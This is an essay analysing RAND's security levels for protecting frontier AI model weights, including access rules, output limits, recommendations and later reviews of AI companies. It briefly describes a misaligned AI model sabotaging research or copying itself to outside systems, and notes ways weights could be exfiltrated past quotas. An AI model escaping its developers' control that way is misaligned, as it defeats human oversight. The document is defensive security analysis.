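| How confidently | "can likely thwart" | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" |
| What the system stops | "attack vectors available to" the attackers | The operations themselves |
| Which operations | "most high-priority, high-investment attacks" | "most top-priority operations" |
| Whose operations | "the top cyber-capable state actors" | "the top cyber-capable institutions" |

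The most important change is the loss of confidence in what SL5 achieves. The 2023 report describes an SL5 system as one that would probably withstand attack, while the 2024 report requires only that someone could reasonably argue that it would. The attackers may also have become harder to stop, since a state could have many high-priority operations but only a few at OC5.

The other changes matter less. The definition no longer needs to mention high investment, because OC5 already implies it. "Institutions" is broader than "state actors", but RAND's explanation of SL5 mentions only nation-states. Switching from attack vectors to operations is an improvement, because a system that resists each method fairly well can still fall to a team that tries many.

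### How RAND built the benchmarks

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, which lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum for that level. Each benchmark includes the measures from all lower levels. The measures have to protect a model during training, research, internal use, public access through an API and use on another organisation's machines.

RAND assigned measures to levels mainly by its feasibility scores. If a measure blocks an attack, it belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so programmes against insider threats start at SL3. A company at SL2 therefore has little protection from its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND then revised the lists with its experts, because some measures work only in combination and others, such as backup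 layers of defence, don't correspond to any one attack.

### Access to the weights, from SL3 to SL5

The rules on access to the weights tighten quickly as the security level rises. At SL2, RAND lets the whole relevant development team use the weights, and researchers may make extra copies on internal servers if each copy meets the same security rules.

At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

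- They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers send text and get text back, while researchers can also send in the correction signals that fine-tuning requires.
- They can run any code they like in a secure environment that releases very little data, for instance less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

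Certification is difficult because seemingly harmless functions can expose all the weights. For example, RAND points out that an engineer can repeatedly run a function that looks up a single weight until it has returned all of them. Many popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings also fail these rules because they need full access.

RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the output-limited environment, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

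RAND's examples of output limits don't fit together well. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. In a year, one researcher using the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes, or 1.2% of a one-terabyte model, and 50 researchers would take out 60%.

RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, because a compressed copy or part of the model might work nearly as well. On that assumption, a lone insider would need more than eight years to steal a one-terabyte model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The quota is therefore a good defence against one dishonest employee, but a company would have to depend on its monitoring against an intruder who has taken over many accounts.

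At SL4, the company keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, which may be a single machine or a whole data centre. All traffic passes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Even two people together can't physically reach the machines without further approval. Changes to the code that controls access take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to spot malicious ones.

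The output limit now applies to every connection, including those that carry answers to customers, and hardware enforces it. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes, or a few hundred English words, per second. A popular service produces far more text than that, so the company would have to divide the output among many setups, each with its own limit. Twenty setups could together release as much data in a year as the whole model contains. This may help explain why the experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

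At SL5, the company has two options. One is a completely isolated network. Data may leave it only rarely, after a strict review by several people, and never at more than 50 gigabytes a month. The other is a machine-learning version of a hardware security module, which is a sealed device that uses secret keys without revealing them. This version would run and fine-tune the model but be physically unable to output its weights. In both cases, nobody may work with the system alone, armed guards protect it, and a lost encryption key cannot be recovered.

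The volume limits don't become steadily stricter with each level. For a one-terabyte model, SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month, twelve times what SL4 would allow through a setup's connections. SL5 is still much safer, because several people must approve each transfer from the isolated network, and the storage device used can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. But a company that copied RAND's figures without checking them against the size of its own model could set a limit too high to restrict much.

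The special hardware is the weakest part of the SL5 benchmark. RAND says it avoided measures that require novel research or might not be feasible, but it knew of no existing device of this kind and left many design questions open. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but this US standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

### The recommendations

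RAND's summary highlights eight urgent priorities that frontier AI companies had not yet fully implemented. RAND thought most of them were feasible within about a year if companies prioritized them. The table shows where each one belongs in the benchmarks and whether Metta and colleagues report anything similar in the 2023 version.

| Priority | Level | Trace in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a security plan that covers all the main threats to the weights | None in particular | None known |
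| Keep all copies of the weights on a few controlled and monitored systems | SL2 or SL3 | None known |
| Reduce the number of people with access | SL3 | None known |
| Make the interfaces to the model resistant to copying | SL3 | None known |
| Set up programmes against insider threats | SL3 | None known |
| Build several layers of defence | SL3 | None known |
| Hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the attackers | SL3 | Yes, as regular red-teaming at SL5 |
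| Use confidential computing, which protects the weights inside secure hardware while the model runs | SL4 | None known |

Most of these measures belong to SL3, so the list is in effect a plan for stopping criminals and insiders. Confidential computing is the exception. RAND admits it is harder to introduce than the rest, but includes it because of the strong industry consensus behind it. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks.

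RAND is inconsistent about the second priority. In the main text, it calls centralising the copies a critical part of SL2, but in the detailed benchmark it accepts untracked copies at SL2 and forbids them only at SL3.

"None known" means only that the surviving accounts don't mention the recommendation. Some of the ideas already existed in 2023. For example, VentureBeat quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft.

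RAND says companies should soon start work on protections against the most capable states, such as physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights, and isolated networks for training and research. The isolated networks correspond to the air-gapped network in the 2023 interim report.

RAND states that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Metta and colleagues use stronger wording in their account of the interim report ("almost certainly" and "extensive collaboration"), but that wording may not be RAND's. RAND adds that developing and installing the necessary measures could take, for example, five years, and doubts that this will happen unless someone actively asks for it.

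### From a goal for everyone to a choice

The final report doesn't repeat the advice that every frontier laboratory should aim for SL5. RAND instead says the right level depends on what a model can do, whether its abilities could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere. RAND also says the levels alone don't imply how secure any company has to be.

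If Metta and colleagues summarised the interim report accurately, this is the largest change in the recommendations. It makes the advice easier to defend, because a company whose model offers nothing that people can't already download would gain little from armed guards and a sealed network. The change also suits risk-based policies such as Anthropic's. Metta and colleagues had already suggested using the levels in such policies, and imagined a company that had to reach SL4 before training a model above Anthropic's threshold for mass harm.

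RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. But if SL5 takes five years to build, a company that waits until it has a model worth protecting at that level will be years too late. RAND makes an exception for companies that must climb several levels within a few years, and advises them to begin the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones.

### Objections to the levels

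The experts' disagreement about defending against states also affects whether the higher security levels are achievable or necessary. Some told RAND that nothing can seriously hinder a top-priority operation, in which case nobody will ever reach SL5. Others thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 a waste of money.

The pessimists may be right about SL5, and RAND's weaker definition is closer to their view. Defending against states is still worthwhile, because a leading state's ordinary operations far outnumber its top-priority ones, and a company at SL4 would be safe from most of the ordinary ones. Even an imperfect SL5 would force a state to use one of its rare top-priority operations to steal the weights.

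A second objection is that formal levels encourage companies to complete a checklist, which shows compliance rather than security. RAND notes that general frameworks such as NIST's have moved away from fixed levels, and that a framework with too many set requirements can distract an organisation from its own needs. But it argues that companies left to themselves reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. This may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but not when a theft could harm others. As a compromise, RAND offers the benchmarks as information for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

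RAND defines the levels by outcomes, which is reasonable but hard to apply because outcomes are difficult to observe. A company that has detected no theft may be secure, but it may also have been lucky or failed to notice a theft. Reviewers will therefore be tempted to count security measures instead. The best safeguards against this are the tests included in the benchmarks. At SL4, for example, RAND wants software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself out to the internet. Such tests can reveal a failure, but they can't show that a company would withstand an attack by a thousand experts with a billion dollars, because no red team can imitate one.

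### The levels in use

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adopts the security goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures in the benchmarks. The company can then update its defences as technology changes, but outsiders have no agreed list to check them against.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out more detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Their first draft, dated March 2026, adds to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

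Thiergart and colleagues want frontier companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though they don't ask every company to operate at that level. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. RAND's example of five years, counted from 2024, would suggest a date close to this. But the two projects aren't independent, since Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Phil Venables and Vijay Bolina advised both.

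The draft closely follows RAND's proposal for an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are separate areas within an air-gapped network. Each enclave stays in one building, and physical limits on bandwidth would prevent theft even if other defences failed. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

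Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid RAND's hardest problem, how to secure a model that millions of people use over the internet. They mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. The network they describe is for development, training and internal use.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers research secrets, tampering and availability, as well as the theft of weights. It treats a misaligned AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat. Like RAND, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can manage alone. They leave open whether private background checks could ever be thorough enough without government help.

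Current practice is well below this. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. EconoTimes (2026) gives the same rating in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, but Mehta (2026) puts both companies below level 3 in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

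The rating comes from anonymous sources, but it suggests slow progress. In May 2024, RAND estimated that most of the urgent measures, which mainly belong to SL3, would take only about a year. Two and a half years later, two of the leading AI companies had barely reached SL3, if at all. SL3 is also the first level meant to stop insiders, so a company just below it may be unable to stop its own employees from taking the weights.
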